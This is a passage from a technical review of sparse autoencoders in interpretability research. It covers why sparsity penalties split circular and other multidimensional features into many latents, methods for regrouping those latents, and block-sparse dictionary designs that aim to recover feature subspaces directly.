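### Why the $\ell_1$ penalty favours extra atoms

Now let as many latents be active as the code needs, and charge for the sum of their coefficients. On the circle, the cheapest exact code for a point uses the two neighbouring rays. Averaged over the circle, its cost per unit length is

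$$\frac{\tan(\pi/N)}{\pi/N}.$$

With four rays (the two basis directions and their opposites), the coefficients sum to 1.273 on average. This average can never fall below 1, because the coefficients must add up to at least the length of the point.

| Rays | Mean $\ell_1$ cost, exact reconstruction | Worst error with one active ray |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.273 | 71% |
| 8 | 1.055 | 38% |
| 24 | 1.006 | 13% |
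| 32 | 1.003 | 10% |

Most of the reduction in loss comes from the first few extra atoms. Going from 4 rays to 8 lowers the loss by 0.218, and going from 8 to 24 lowers it by only another 0.049.

Dalili and Mahdavi prove that an extra atom helps in any dimension above one. They consider a single feature distributed uniformly over a sphere of radius $t$, a dictionary of unit atoms, and the loss $\tfrac12\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\|c\|_1$, with the best possible code $c$ for every input. If the dictionary is an orthonormal basis of the feature's $b$-dimensional subspace, the penalty shrinks each non-zero coefficient by $\lambda$. When all $b$ coefficients are non-zero, this leaves an error of $\lambda$ along every axis.

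Add a unit atom whose coordinates in the basis are $v=(v_1,\dots,v_b)$. On inputs whose signs match those of $v$, its inner product with the leftover error is $\lambda\|v\|_1$. A small coefficient on the new atom therefore reduces the squared-error term at the rate $\lambda\|v\|_1$ and raises the penalty at the rate $\lambda$. Since $\|v\|_1>1$ for every unit vector off the axes, the loss falls. For $\lambda<t/\sqrt b$, the average loss drops by at least

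$$\frac{\lambda^2}{2}\,(\|v\|_1-1)^2\times\Pr(\text{signs match and all coefficients are non-zero}).$$

The new atom does not enlarge the dictionary's span, so the improvement comes entirely from a lower penalty. Dalili and Mahdavi also show that a basis padded with duplicate atoms is not a local minimum, because an arbitrarily small rotation of a duplicate lowers the loss.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, works out when this process ends. Once a dictionary is locally optimal, another atom can lower the loss only if some activation has a residual longer than $\lambda$. On the circle, the residual midway between two adjacent rays out of $N$ has length $\lambda/\cos(\pi/N)$, which is always greater than $\lambda$, so no finite number of atoms is enough for a continuous circle, although the gains soon become tiny. If the data consist of exactly seven weekday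 states, the process stops at seven atoms. In general, a wide enough dictionary has an optimal solution with one atom for every ray of data, where rays start at the SAE's bias.

Hierarchies of one-dimensional features also split, so split latents don't prove that a feature is multidimensional. Dorrell shows that an optimal dictionary cannot contain both a "dog" latent and a "labrador" latent that is active only when the "dog" latent is, unless their atoms point in the same direction. The loss is lower if the latents are never active together, as with one latent per breed. In an SAE trained on GPT-2, Dorrell found no violation of the underlying condition among 14 million pairs of latents.

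### Does the argument cover TopK?

Dalili and Mahdavi state that their $\ell_1$ result does not cover TopK training. A TopK SAE limits the number of active latents but does not penalise the size of their coefficients. If two active latents are always available to represent a circular feature, three or four rays reconstruct it exactly, and adding more atoms does not reduce the error.

In a TopK SAE, however, all features share a limited number of active latents. An atom that points at a frequent value on the circle can replace two active latents with one, which frees a latent for another feature. The geometric cause therefore still applies in a weaker form, but nobody seems to have proved how strong the effect is.

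*C²R* (2026) argues that neither the $\ell_1$ penalty nor TopK can distinguish a whole feature from a split one, because both apply to each input separately. Suppose a feature always has strength 1, and two latents with the same direction each activate on half of its occurrences. Each occurrence still activates one latent with coefficient 1, so the $\ell_1$ penalty and the number of active latents stay the same. *C²R* instead takes the Euclidean norm of each latent's coefficients over a batch of inputs and sums these norms across latents. In this example, the split raises that sum by a factor of $\sqrt2$.

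A lower training loss is therefore weak evidence that a wider SAE has found more features. Shi and colleagues describe an extreme case from Makelov and colleagues. On one test distribution, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower combined error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary with two latents.

### Do common features crowd out rare ones?

The calculations so far treat extra atoms as free. In an SAE of fixed size, each latent assigned to a circle is unavailable for other features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model the trade-off. A feature manifold is the curved set of values that a multidimensional feature takes, such as a circle. If feature $i$ occurs on a share $p_i$ of inputs and has $n_i$ latents, the SAE minimises

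$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_i n_i=N,$$

where $L_i(n)$ is the loss on feature $i$ when $n$ latents reconstruct it. The model assumes that the features' subspaces are orthogonal and that each latent serves only one feature, so it leaves out superposition.

If every feature is a single direction with a fixed strength, its first latent brings the whole improvement. The SAE then learns the $N$ most common features, and doubling its size doubles the number it finds. For manifolds, the loss may keep falling slowly as $n^{-\beta}$. If the frequencies fall as $p_i\propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the best allocation is $n_i\propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}$, and the outcome depends on which exponent is larger:

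- If $\beta>\alpha$, the number of features found still grows in proportion to $N$.
- If $\beta<\alpha$, it grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, so the share of latents that find new features tends to zero.

With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.05$, for example, an SAE ten times as large finds only five times as many features. A single manifold can cause this shortfall. In a simulation where the most common feature was a manifold and all others were single directions, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

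Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial manifolds to see whether $\beta$ can be that small. The loss on a sphere of fixed radius with 6 to 8 dimensions was still falling at 10,000 latents, with $\beta$ around 0.05. When the radius varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about $2b$ latents, which is enough for one atom at each end of each axis.

Varying the radius does not remove the incentive to split, because the $\ell_1$ penalty on the circle is proportional to the radius and extra rays reduce it at every radius. The one-pass encoder is a more likely explanation. A latent needs a negative offset to be active only on a short arc, but an offset that produces the right arc at radius 1 produces a wider one at radius 2 and may switch the latent off entirely at radius 0.5. Without offsets, every latent is active on half of each circle, and each unit of its activity contributes,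 on average, at most $\pi/4$ towards the reconstruction. The mean penalty of an exact code is therefore at least $4/\pi\approx1.273$, however many latents there are, and four rays already achieve that.

The $\ell_1$ theorem assumes the best possible code for every input, so it shows what the penalty favours but not what an ordinary encoder can achieve. Real features often vary in intensity as well as direction. Michaud and colleagues consider this the strongest argument that manifolds do little harm in practice.

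They leave open which case applies to language models, since neither exponent is known. To estimate $\alpha$ roughly, they measured how often latents are active in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. The frequencies fell with rank, with slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, which they read as $\alpha\approx0.5$ to $0.7$. But their model defines the slope as $-(1+\alpha)$, so these slopes would make $\alpha$ negative and favour the harmless case. The measurement is weak evidence anyway, because splitting changes how often latents are active.

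### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold that spans $b$ dimensions. It captures the manifold to within $\varepsilon$ if there is one fixed set $S^*$ of at most $b$ atoms such that

$$\Big\|x-\sum_{i\in S^*}c_i(x)\,a_i\Big\|\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every }x\text{ on the manifold.}$$

In shattering, the SAE uses many more than $b$ atoms, and different regions of the manifold activate nearly disjoint sets of them. In dilution, the SAE also uses many atoms, but several redundant atoms are active at each point, and neighbouring points share most of them. Bhalla and colleagues call both patterns tiling.

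The definition of capture is too strict for an ordinary SAE, whose coefficients are non-negative. Two atoms can then reach only a wedge of the plane, so reconstructing a circle around the origin takes at least three.

Their capture theorem has these conditions:

1. The dictionary contains exactly $b$ atoms that span the manifold's subspace.
2. No two atoms in the dictionary overlap by $1/(2b-1)$ or more.
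3. The SAE reconstructs every point on the manifold to within $\varepsilon$.

An idealised decoder, which computes the code using orthogonal matching pursuit on the learned dictionary, then captures the manifold with an error of order $\varepsilon$. The first condition assumes much of what we would like to prove, since it requires the right atoms to exist already. The overlap condition is also hard to meet. For a plane it requires overlaps below ⅓, but any three atoms in a plane include two that overlap by at least ½. The theorem therefore excludes any dictionary with three atoms in the circle's plane, although using three atoms is the simplest way to reconstruct the whole circle with non-negative coefficients. Matching pursuit needs only two because it allows negative coefficients.

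To test the idea, Bhalla and colleagues placed 48 manifolds in random subspaces of a 128-dimensional space. The manifolds were six versions each of eight shapes, including circles, spheres, tori and helices. Each sample summed points from four manifolds, and the TopK SAEs had 512 latents, of which between 3 and 25 were active. They scored each manifold by how much of its variance the SAE's own code could reconstruct with only the best $b$ atoms.

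Capture was highest with about four active latents, which was also the number of active manifolds. With fewer, atoms represented several unrelated manifolds, and with many more, each manifold was spread across redundant atoms. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found a similar optimum for one-dimensional features. On average, 11 features were active, and an SAE with 11 active latents recovered the features exactly. With 5 active latents, every latent mixed several features, but with 18, many latents were still correct.

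The position of the peak in the manifold test is puzzling, however, because four manifolds of these shapes span between ten and eleven dimensions on average, so four active latents cannot supply a full basis for each. The evidence for a decline with fewer active latents comes from a single setting, three active latents. The 48 subspaces have about 126 dimensions in total, just under the 128 available, so the test does not involve superposition by the paper's own criterion.

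### Is tiling a failure?

Brains use tiling codes too. Each place cell in the hippocampus is active in one small part of an animal's surroundings, so the active cells together indicate the animal's position. *Neuroscience-inspired online unsupervised learning algorithms* (2019) describes a similarity-preserving objective for which tiling a circle is optimal. In the limit of many units, each unit's response is a cosine of the angle, cut off at zero. An SAE latent with a negative offset computes the same function on a circle of fixed radius.

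The best example from a language model is in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters since the last line break along a curve, and six dimensions hold 95% of the variance of the average activations for counts from 1 to 150. Ten latents tile this curve with overlapping ranges. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and for most counts two are active at once. Together, the ten latents reconstruct the curve closely, with slight kinks near their atoms.

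Ten atoms are enough here, even though the curve spans six dimensions, because a curve does not fill a range of directions and the covering theorem doesn't apply to it. The tiles also led Gurnee and colleagues to the mechanism, and similar tiles appeared in dictionaries of different sizes.

The number of tiles often reflects the SAE more than the model. On a continuous circle, it depends on the penalty and the dictionary's width. The position of the tiles is also arbitrary, because turning them all by the same angle leaves the loss unchanged. The character-count curve has a beginning and an end, which may be why its tiles were more reproducible. Gurnee and colleagues describe a "complexity tax" from having to interpret many small pieces and their interactions, and they found the geometric description simpler where they could construct one. Bhalla and colleagues also point out that changing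 a single tile can push an activation off the manifold. Interventions on individual latents may therefore be unreliable.

When tiling splits a feature, the tiles still determine its subspace if we know which ones belong together. For example, two neighbouring tiles on a circle span its plane. Dilution makes the groups of tiles harder to find, because each point activates several redundant atoms and the same atom can belong to many overlapping sets. Bhalla and colleagues therefore regard dilution, rather than tiling itself, as the obstacle to interpretation.

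## How split are such features in trained models, and can the pieces be regrouped?

Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle in 2024 by regrouping the latents of flat SAEs. They argued that the sparsity penalty would lead an SAE to cover a two-dimensional feature with many atoms pointing in similar directions, instead of just two atoms, so a cluster of similar atoms should indicate a multidimensional feature.

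### Circles from clustered atoms

For GPT-2, they divided about 25,000 latents at layer 7 into 1,000 clusters by the angles between their atoms. They then ran activations through the SAE with all latents outside one cluster set to zero, and plotted the principal components of the output. In about 500 clusters, they found three circles, one each for the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century, all in order. The circle usually appeared in the second and third components. The first component tracked how strongly the feature was active, so the full shape is closer to a cone. An automatic score based on their two tests of reducibility ranked the three clusters 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000, respectively.

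Mistral 7B's SAE had 65,536 atoms, too many for the same method, so they instead linked each atom to its two nearest neighbours, dropped links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected set as a cluster. They inspected about 2,000 of the 2,700 clusters and again found the days of the week and the months, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and the seasons among the months. They found no other feature that was clearly irreducible. Such features may be rare or have more than two dimensions, or the clustering may miss them.

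The geometry suggests that the clustering misses some features. When $N$ atoms divide a circle evenly, neighbours have a cosine similarity of $\cos(360^\circ/N)$, which is 0.87 for twelve atoms, 0.62 for seven and 0.31 for five. A cutoff of 0.5 therefore keeps the circle in one cluster only if the SAE has split it into at least six atoms. A pair of orthogonal atoms, or one atom at each end of every axis, has no positive similarities. So the method can miss features that an SAE represents with few atoms. A different cutoff would not help much, because in Mistral 7B a low one merged everything into a single cluster and a high one left every latent on its own.

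### Does the model use the circles?

To test this, Engels and colleagues used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143 right. GPT-2 failed at both tasks, although it has the circles too.

They took the top five principal components of the activations at the day's token and fitted a linear map from them to a circle. They then moved an activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's entire activation.

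The plane they found by clustering SAE latents worked nearly as well. They measured the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the new one, so a more negative number means a stronger effect. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, this difference averaged −2.01 with the SAE plane and −2.58 with the fitted one. When they used the same two planes at layer 6, the SAE plane still gave −2.32, but the fitted plane gave 0.03. This is the best evidence that regrouped latents can recover a subspace that the model uses, rather than just a pattern in one set of prompts.

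Engels and colleagues concluded that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) revised this conclusion in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, where they found that Llama-3.1-8B arranges the months in a circle but does not use that circle to add. To find the month six months after August, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 in base 10 and then converts 14 to February. It computes the sum with circular features whose periods suit ordinary addition, such as 2, 5 and 10, using the same 28 neurons at layer 18 for every task. The earlier interventions are compatible with this because they show only that later layers read the day or month from its plane, not how those layers use it.

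Numbers are a hard case for regrouping. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* explains that the model represents 17 by its position on several circles at once, one for each remainder: 1 after division by 2, 2 after division by 5, and 7 after division by 10. Moving along all the circles together changed the month the model named, although the researchers acknowledged that enlarging the circles to many times their natural size left a gap in this evidence. If every number activates every circle, counting how often latents are active together cannot show which latents belong to the same circle.

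### How many latents does one feature take?

Bhalla and colleagues measured the splitting at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained five types of SAE on 500 million tokens: the standard $\ell_1$ type; TopK; BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents over a whole batch; JumpReLU, which learns an activation threshold for each latent; and Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size. The SAEs had 32,768 or 65,536 latents. They analyzed only the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance.

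To isolate a feature, they varied one value in a fixed sentence, such as the number in "They are 40 years old", and recorded the activation at the last token. The features included ages, temperatures, colours, days, years and places.

They then added atoms one at a time, always choosing the atom whose direction explained the most remaining variance. At each step, they reconstructed the feature using only the SAE's own coefficients for the chosen atoms. If an SAE captured a feature of dimension $b$, the explained variance would level off after about $b$ atoms. Averaged over features and SAE types, it levelled off well after $b$ atoms.

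Some of the excess may come from the test. Non-negative coefficients require at least $b+1$ atoms to cover a feature that surrounds the origin. The prompts also vary in more than the intended feature. The weekday prompts, for example, include different times of day, so some of the added atoms may represent the time. Bhalla and colleagues knew what each feature contributed to an activation in their synthetic data, but in a language model we can observe only the total.

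The latents that respond to years show how hard it is to say what counts as a piece. In most of the SAEs, some latents responded to the year's last digit, and so were active once every ten years, while others responded to the decade. Bhalla and colleagues interpret these as overlapping tiles of a single curve. But Feucht and colleagues found circles of period 10 for numbers in the same model, which would produce the same periodic responses. The SAEs may therefore have separated two features, digit and decade, rather than split one.

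Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 latents that respond to month names in the Mistral 7B SAE that Engels and colleagues had trained. The twelve that contributed most to the representation of the months supplied only 28% of the total activation of the 77, so no small subset dominates. This SAE has about 285 active latents per token, so it probably doesn't split the months for lack of active latents. However, some of the 77 may respond to other properties of the same words, such as their role in dates, so the months could be split into fewer than 77 pieces.

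Splitting looks milder across the dictionary as a whole. Dalili and Mahdavi clustered the atoms of this SAE and of one for GPT-2 by direction, and divided the number of atoms in each cluster by the number of principal components needed to hold 80% of their variance. The median ratio was 1.67 for Mistral 7B and 2.18 for GPT-2. Equally dissimilar atoms with no redundancy would have a ratio between 1.25 and 1.5, because 80% of their variance fits into about 80% of their dimensions. The typical cluster is therefore only slightly redundant. But clustering by direction does not group pieces that point in different directions, so these ratios may understate the splitting.

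### Grouping latents by when they are active

Regrouping the pieces is the overcomplete counterpart of Theis's algorithm for complete bases, which runs independent component analysis and then sorts the components into groups. In the complete case, whitening makes all the components' directions orthogonal, so the sorting has to rely on the components' statistics instead.

An SAE makes the sorting harder because it may give a source any number of latents, with only a few active at a time. In the complete case, a source of dimension $b$ gets exactly $b$ components, and usually all of them are non-zero when the source is active.

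Rosenblum and colleagues developed their clustering method for blocks that have one atom per dimension. It starts from a flat dictionary and flat codes, then merges the blocks that are most often active together. After merging, it recomputes the codes block by block and updates all atoms of a block together, which can correct earlier grouping mistakes in the next round.

The clustering works if the atoms of a block are active together and the flat codes are accurate. In noiseless simulations with a known dictionary of three-dimensional blocks, it found every block with up to five blocks active. It failed with six because the pursuit that computes the flat codes could no longer find the sparsest ones. When the dictionary was unknown too, the full method outperformed ordinary dictionary learning with up to three active blocks, but not with four or more.

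This rule fails when a feature shatters, because the pieces then exclude each other. Suppose an SAE has one latent per weekday. The latents for Tuesday and Thursday are almost never active on the same token, so the rule gives no reason to merge them. Because the algorithm requires no minimum overlap for a merger, it will instead merge the Tuesday latent with some other latent that is often active on the same tokens, such as one for dates or capitalised words.

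### Couplings of either sign

Bhalla and colleagues treat mutual exclusion as evidence that two latents belong together. They use the Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets and which neuroscientists have applied to groups of neurons. Let $s_i=+1$ if latent $i$ is active and $-1$ if it is not. The model gives each pattern of active latents the probability

$$p(s)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Big).$$

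The number $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ is active. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if latents $i$ and $j$ are active together more often than expected given the other latents, negative if they are active together less often, and zero exactly when they are independent given all the others.

If there are only two latents, the coupling has a simple formula. Let $P_{11}$ be the share of tokens on which both are active, $P_{00}$ the share on which neither is, and $P_{10}$ and $P_{01}$ the shares on which only one is. Then

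$$J=\tfrac14\ln\frac{P_{11}P_{00}}{P_{10}P_{01}} .$$

The table compares this coupling with the ordinary correlation for two latents that are each active on 1% of tokens.

| When one latent is active, the other is active | Correlation | Coupling |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 0.49 | 1.32 |
| 1% of the time (chance) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% of the time | −0.009 | −0.58 |

In the last row, the latents co-occur far less often than chance would predict, but their correlation is almost zero because two rare latents would seldom co-occur anyway. The coupling still reflects this because it depends on ratios.

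To fit the couplings, the pipeline predicts the state of each latent from the states of all the others, with a penalty that removes weak links. It then applies Louvain community detection to the absolute couplings $|J_{ij}|$ to find groups of latents with strong links inside them and weak links between them. Finally, it keeps the groups whose codes vary mainly along a few principal components.

Once a group is known, the signs of its couplings help identify its regime. Mostly positive couplings mean the latents are active together, as in capture. Mostly negative couplings indicate shattering, and a mixture indicates dilution. Bhalla and colleagues expect clear groups under capture and shattering but not under dilution, where they place trained SAEs.

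In the synthetic test with 48 manifolds, the groups were clearest when about 8 to 16 latents were active, roughly one for each dimension of the manifolds active at a time.

In real activations, it takes a lot of data to notice that two rare latents co-occur less often than chance. If each is active on one token in 10,000, they coincide by chance only once in 100 million tokens. We would need about 300 million tokens without a coincidence to be 95% confident that a given pair co-occurs less often than chance. An SAE with 32,768 latents has 537 million pairs, and testing them all takes around 2 billion tokens if we want to expect no more than about one false alarm. With labels, the task is much easier. On prompts that always name a weekday, each pair of seven equally frequent latents would coincide by chance once in 49 prompts, so about 150 prompts are enough.

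The pipeline's final check can also reject a correct group. If seven weekday latents are never active together, their codes lie along seven separate axes, so a few principal components won't explain most of the variance, even though the latents' decoded contributions could all lie in one plane. Applying the check to the decoded contributions instead would avoid this problem.

### Which similarity measure works?

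Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity between latents:

- the cosine similarity of their atoms
- the probability that one is active given that the other is
- the correlation of their activation strengths
- pointwise mutual information, which compares how often they are active together with chance
- the Ising coupling

They used labels to select the top three latents for each of three features: colours, days and temperature. A good measure should give high values to pairs of latents from the same feature and low values to pairs from different features. The Ising coupling and the conditional probability separated the features most cleanly, while cosine similarity and correlation did not separate them.

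This comparison covers only nine latents, which form nine pairs within features and 27 between features. It also does not test latents that exclude each other, the case where the Ising model seems most useful. The conditional probability is high only for latents that are active together, so its success suggests that the selected latents did not exclude each other. A simple count of co-activations worked about as well here. Whether negative couplings can reunite a shattered feature in a language model remains untested.

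For the days and colours, Bhalla and colleagues also compared ways to display a feature from its three latents. Projecting the activations onto the span of the three atoms reproduced the original shape better than summing the latents' contributions, so the atoms retained more of the geometry than the codes did. The projection also picks up interference from any other active feature that overlaps the span, but this interference stays nearly constant across prompts that vary mainly in one feature.

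They then ran the full pipeline without labels on a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 latents, 64 of them active per token. The pipeline found separate groups for temperature, colours and political bias, which they already knew from labelled data. It also found a group they had not known about, which represents the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. These examples show that the pipeline can suggest new features, but they do not establish what share of a model's multidimensional features it finds or how many of its groups are spurious. Bhalla and colleagues describe this kind of analysis as a workaround rather than a solution.

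### A test with known features

Synthetic data can provide such a score. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) placed 128 features in a 128-dimensional space. Half were straight lines, and the rest were curved shapes, such as circles, helices and tori, that each span two or three dimensions. The subspaces have at least 192 dimensions in total, so this test involves superposition, unlike the one by Bhalla and colleagues.

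Each of the 300,000 samples was a sum of four features. The features occurred independently in one version of the data, and some tended to occur together in the other. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained a TopK SAE with twelve active latents and regrouped its atoms in two ways, both based on when the latents were active. They matched each true feature to the atom or group whose activity correlated with it most, and calculated how much of the feature's variance that atom or group reconstructed ($R^2$).

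| Unit matched to each feature | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| Single atom | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Group from ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Group from partial correlations | 0.65 | 0.59 |

The score for single atoms is a weak measure of the dictionary's quality. With non-negative coefficients, one atom can explain at most half the variance of a line centred on the origin, and at most a quarter of the variance of a circle. If the features are centred in this way, even an ideal flat dictionary would score only around 0.4.

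When features are independent, regrouping nearly doubles the score, which means much of the missing structure is still present in the other atoms. But even the better method leaves 35% of the variance unexplained, and a block dictionary trained on the same data scores higher, at 0.77.

When features are correlated, ValuePCA loses most of its advantage over single atoms. Jerpelea and Ananthram attribute this to false mergers, in which the method groups latents of different features because they are often active together. Partial correlations are much more robust. They measure how strongly two latents are related after accounting for all the others, which is also the idea behind the Ising couplings. Suppose feature A often occurs with B and with C, but B and C are otherwise unconnected. Accounting for A removes the apparent link between B and C, but not the link between A and B, which is direct.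 Ising couplings should have the same limitation, so they cannot fully distinguish two pieces of one feature from two features that often occur together.

This comparison did not include Ising couplings. Jerpelea and Ananthram had earlier tried an Ising-style analysis, along with correlations between atoms, on SAEs for vision models, but "without great success". Bhalla and colleagues' positive examples come from a language model, so the difference may come from the models, the SAEs or the details of the method.

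### What can regrouping restore?

Regrouping can recover a feature's subspace if the SAE's atoms lie close to that subspace and the grouping is right. It can also make the results of different SAEs comparable. Bhalla and colleagues found that the atoms of different SAEs matched poorly, as did their activations on random text. On inputs from a single manifold, however, the activations matched well, even though the SAEs had divided the manifold into different pieces.

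Activity statistics alone aren't enough to determine which latents form a low-dimensional feature. Latents for ten dog breeds exclude each other just as weekday latents do, and would get similar negative couplings. We can distinguish the two cases by the directions of the atoms, because seven weekday atoms may lie close to one plane while the ten breed atoms may span ten dimensions. It is therefore better to use couplings to propose groups and atoms to determine how many dimensions each group has.

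Regrouping cannot repair an atom that mixes features. An atom halfway between two orthogonal planes is 45° from each, so it distorts whichever group it joins. Louvain detection also assigns each latent to exactly one group, although a latent under dilution may respond to parts of several features. Regrouping also cannot recover a rare feature that an SAE never learned because it used too many latents on common ones.

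The codes are a separate problem because they still come from the flat encoder. If the encoder misses a weakly active piece, that piece will be missing from the group's reconstruction even if the grouping is perfect. We could discard these codes and compute new ones from the regrouped subspaces, for example with the group lasso. The SAE would then only initialize a block dictionary.

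## Do dictionaries built from blocks recover the subspaces?

A dictionary built from blocks needs no regrouping after training. On synthetic activations, such dictionaries recover nearly all of each feature. In trained networks, they keep some concepts whole that flat SAEs split, but nobody knows the true subspaces there, so the evidence for recovery is indirect.

### Selecting blocks by length

The recent block dictionaries share one design. An encoder computes $b$ coordinates for each of $G$ blocks in a single pass. In most versions, the $s$ blocks with the longest coordinate vectors stay active and all others become zero. The decoder then adds up the contributions of the active blocks. Inside an active block, the coordinates can take any values.

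Only the length of a block's code should decide whether the block is active, because the basis within a block is arbitrary. Suppose we instead kept each coordinate only if it exceeded 0.8. A feature value with coordinates (1, 0) would be kept. If we rotated the basis by 45°, the same value would have coordinates (0.71, 0.71) and would be dropped, although its length would still be 1. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), which applies block dictionaries to models that control robots, adds that a block would break up into scalar features if its coordinates could be selected separately.

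For a similar reason, Fel and colleagues allow negative coefficients, which ordinary SAEs set to zero. With orthogonal atoms, non-negative coordinates can represent only a quarter of the directions in a plane and 1/64 of those in six dimensions.

### Does the penalty match the model?

Fel and colleagues derive the penalty on active blocks from their model of activations. Suppose each block is active with probability $p$, independently of the others, and its coordinates are then uniform over a ball of radius $R$. An inactive block multiplies the prior probability of a code by $1-p$. An active one multiplies it by $p/\operatorname{vol}(B_R)$, where $\operatorname{vol}(B_R)$ is the ball's volume, whatever its coordinates are. If the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, taking logarithms shows that the most probable code minimises

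$$\tfrac12\|x-Vz\|^2+\lambda\,|S|,\qquad \lambda=\sigma^2\ln\frac{(1-p)\operatorname{vol}(B_R)}{p},$$

where $|S|$ is the number of active blocks. Other priors change the penalty but not its dependence on length. A Gaussian prior on the coordinates adds a squared-length term, and one that decays exponentially with length leads to the group lasso.

The derivation supports the form of the penalty better than its size. It compares the probability of an exact zero with a probability density, and a density depends on the unit of measurement. If 20 of 4,096 six-dimensional blocks are active on average, $\lambda/\sigma^2$ is 7.0 for $R=1$. With a unit ten times smaller, $R=10$ and the value rises to 20.8. A unit ten times larger gives −6.9, which would turn the penalty into a reward for activating more blocks. Fixing $s$ in advance avoids the choice of $\lambda$.

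### Four block dictionaries

Fel and colleagues propose three versions, which they call block-sparse featurizers. Dalili and Mahdavi propose a fourth, the subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA). In the table, $\Pi_s$ keeps the $s$ longest blocks, $E$ is a free encoder matrix with blocks $E_g$, $r$ is an offset, and $D_g$ is a decoder block whose columns need not be orthogonal.

| Dictionary | Code | Loss, averaged over activations |
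|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | $\Pi_s(Ex+r)$ | $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$ |
| Grassmannian | $\Pi_s(\gamma V^{\top}x)$, orthonormal blocks | $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$ |
| Group lasso | $Ex+r$, each block shortened by $\theta_g$ | $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_g\lVert z_g\rVert$ |
| SASA | $\Pi_s(Ex)$ | $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_g\lVert D_gE_g\rVert_*$ |

The Grassmannian version has the fewest parameters, because its encoder is the transpose of its decoder apart from one learned scale $\gamma$. Training lets the blocks drift from orthonormality and restores it every 20 steps. The group lasso version sets a block's code to zero if it is shorter than the block's learned threshold $\theta_g$. Its penalty applies only while too many blocks are active, which controls their number better than adjusting $\lambda$ alone.

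SASA has nearly the same architecture as the vanilla version and differs mainly in the nuclear norm $\|D_gE_g\|_*$, the sum of the singular values of the map from an activation to the block's contribution. This norm equals the smallest weight-decay penalty, $\tfrac12(\|D_g\|^2+\|E_g\|^2)$, over all encoder and decoder pairs that produce the same map.

All four also use an auxiliary loss to keep parts of the dictionary from going unused. Fel and colleagues train the next $s$ blocks in the ranking to reconstruct what the selected blocks missed. Dalili and Mahdavi train long-inactive coordinates to do the same.

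### What SASA's recovery theorem proves

SASA's theorem covers a single feature distributed uniformly on a sphere of radius $t$ in $b$ dimensions, with one sufficiently wide block active per input. If $0<\lambda<t^2/b$, every global minimum uses only one block, and that block's map spans exactly the feature's subspace.

The proof depends on how the inputs divide among the blocks. For each block $g$, let $M_g$ be the average of $xx^{\top}$ over all inputs, counting those that go to other blocks as zero. The matrices $M_g$ add up to $t^2/b$ times the projector onto the subspace, so none has an eigenvalue above $t^2/b$. This limits how closely a block's reconstructions can match its inputs for a given nuclear norm. A block reaches the limit only if it receives almost every input, because any other block with a positive share of the sphere takes some of the variation in every direction.

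For example, on a circle of radius 1 with $\lambda=0.2$, one block for the whole circle has a loss of 0.36, while two blocks that divide the circle, each taking the points nearest to one axis, have a loss of at least 0.53. The penalty makes the single block's reconstructions 20% too short. Without the penalty, two blocks that both span the plane could share the circle with no increase in loss, so the theorem does not extend to the vanilla or Grassmannian version.

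The theorem describes the best solution for unlimited data. It does not show that training finds this solution, and it does not cover superposed features. When several blocks are active, the error that one block must correct depends on the others, and the matrices $M_g$ no longer add up to a fixed total. Dalili and Mahdavi say the missing step is a proof that the one-pass encoder selects the correct blocks. That proof would still not be enough if two features almost always occur together, because the data would then barely determine one of their subspaces.

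Dalili and Mahdavi also argue that learning a subspace may need fewer activations than learning a split feature, but their bounds do not establish this for small features. By their bound, about 530,000 samples are enough to learn a plane in 768 dimensions with 10% error and 95% confidence. A dictionary that covers a circle in that plane with 16 lines needs at least 86 samples for every line to receive one. The bound for the plane is far too high, since two independent noiseless samples determine it.

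An older paper does cover training. *On the convergence of group-sparse autoencoders* (Theodosis, Tolooshams and colleagues, 2021) analyses a shallow autoencoder whose activation function forces the non-zero units to occur in groups. It proves that, on data from a group-sparse model, the autoencoder's parameters converge to a neighbourhood of the matrix that generated the data. In simulations, this autoencoder also recovered the parameters better than one with ordinary rectified units. The proof supports the idea of training in groups, but it concerns a different architecture from the four above.

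### Recovery on synthetic activations

Fel and colleagues tested their three versions on the kind of data that Jerpelea and Ananthram later used for regrouping. The data had 128 dimensions and 128 features, a mix of lines and curved shapes, with four active in each sample. They scored the results similarly, by how much of each true feature's variance the best-matching block reconstructed.

| Dictionary | Variance reconstructed ($R^2$) |
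|---|---|
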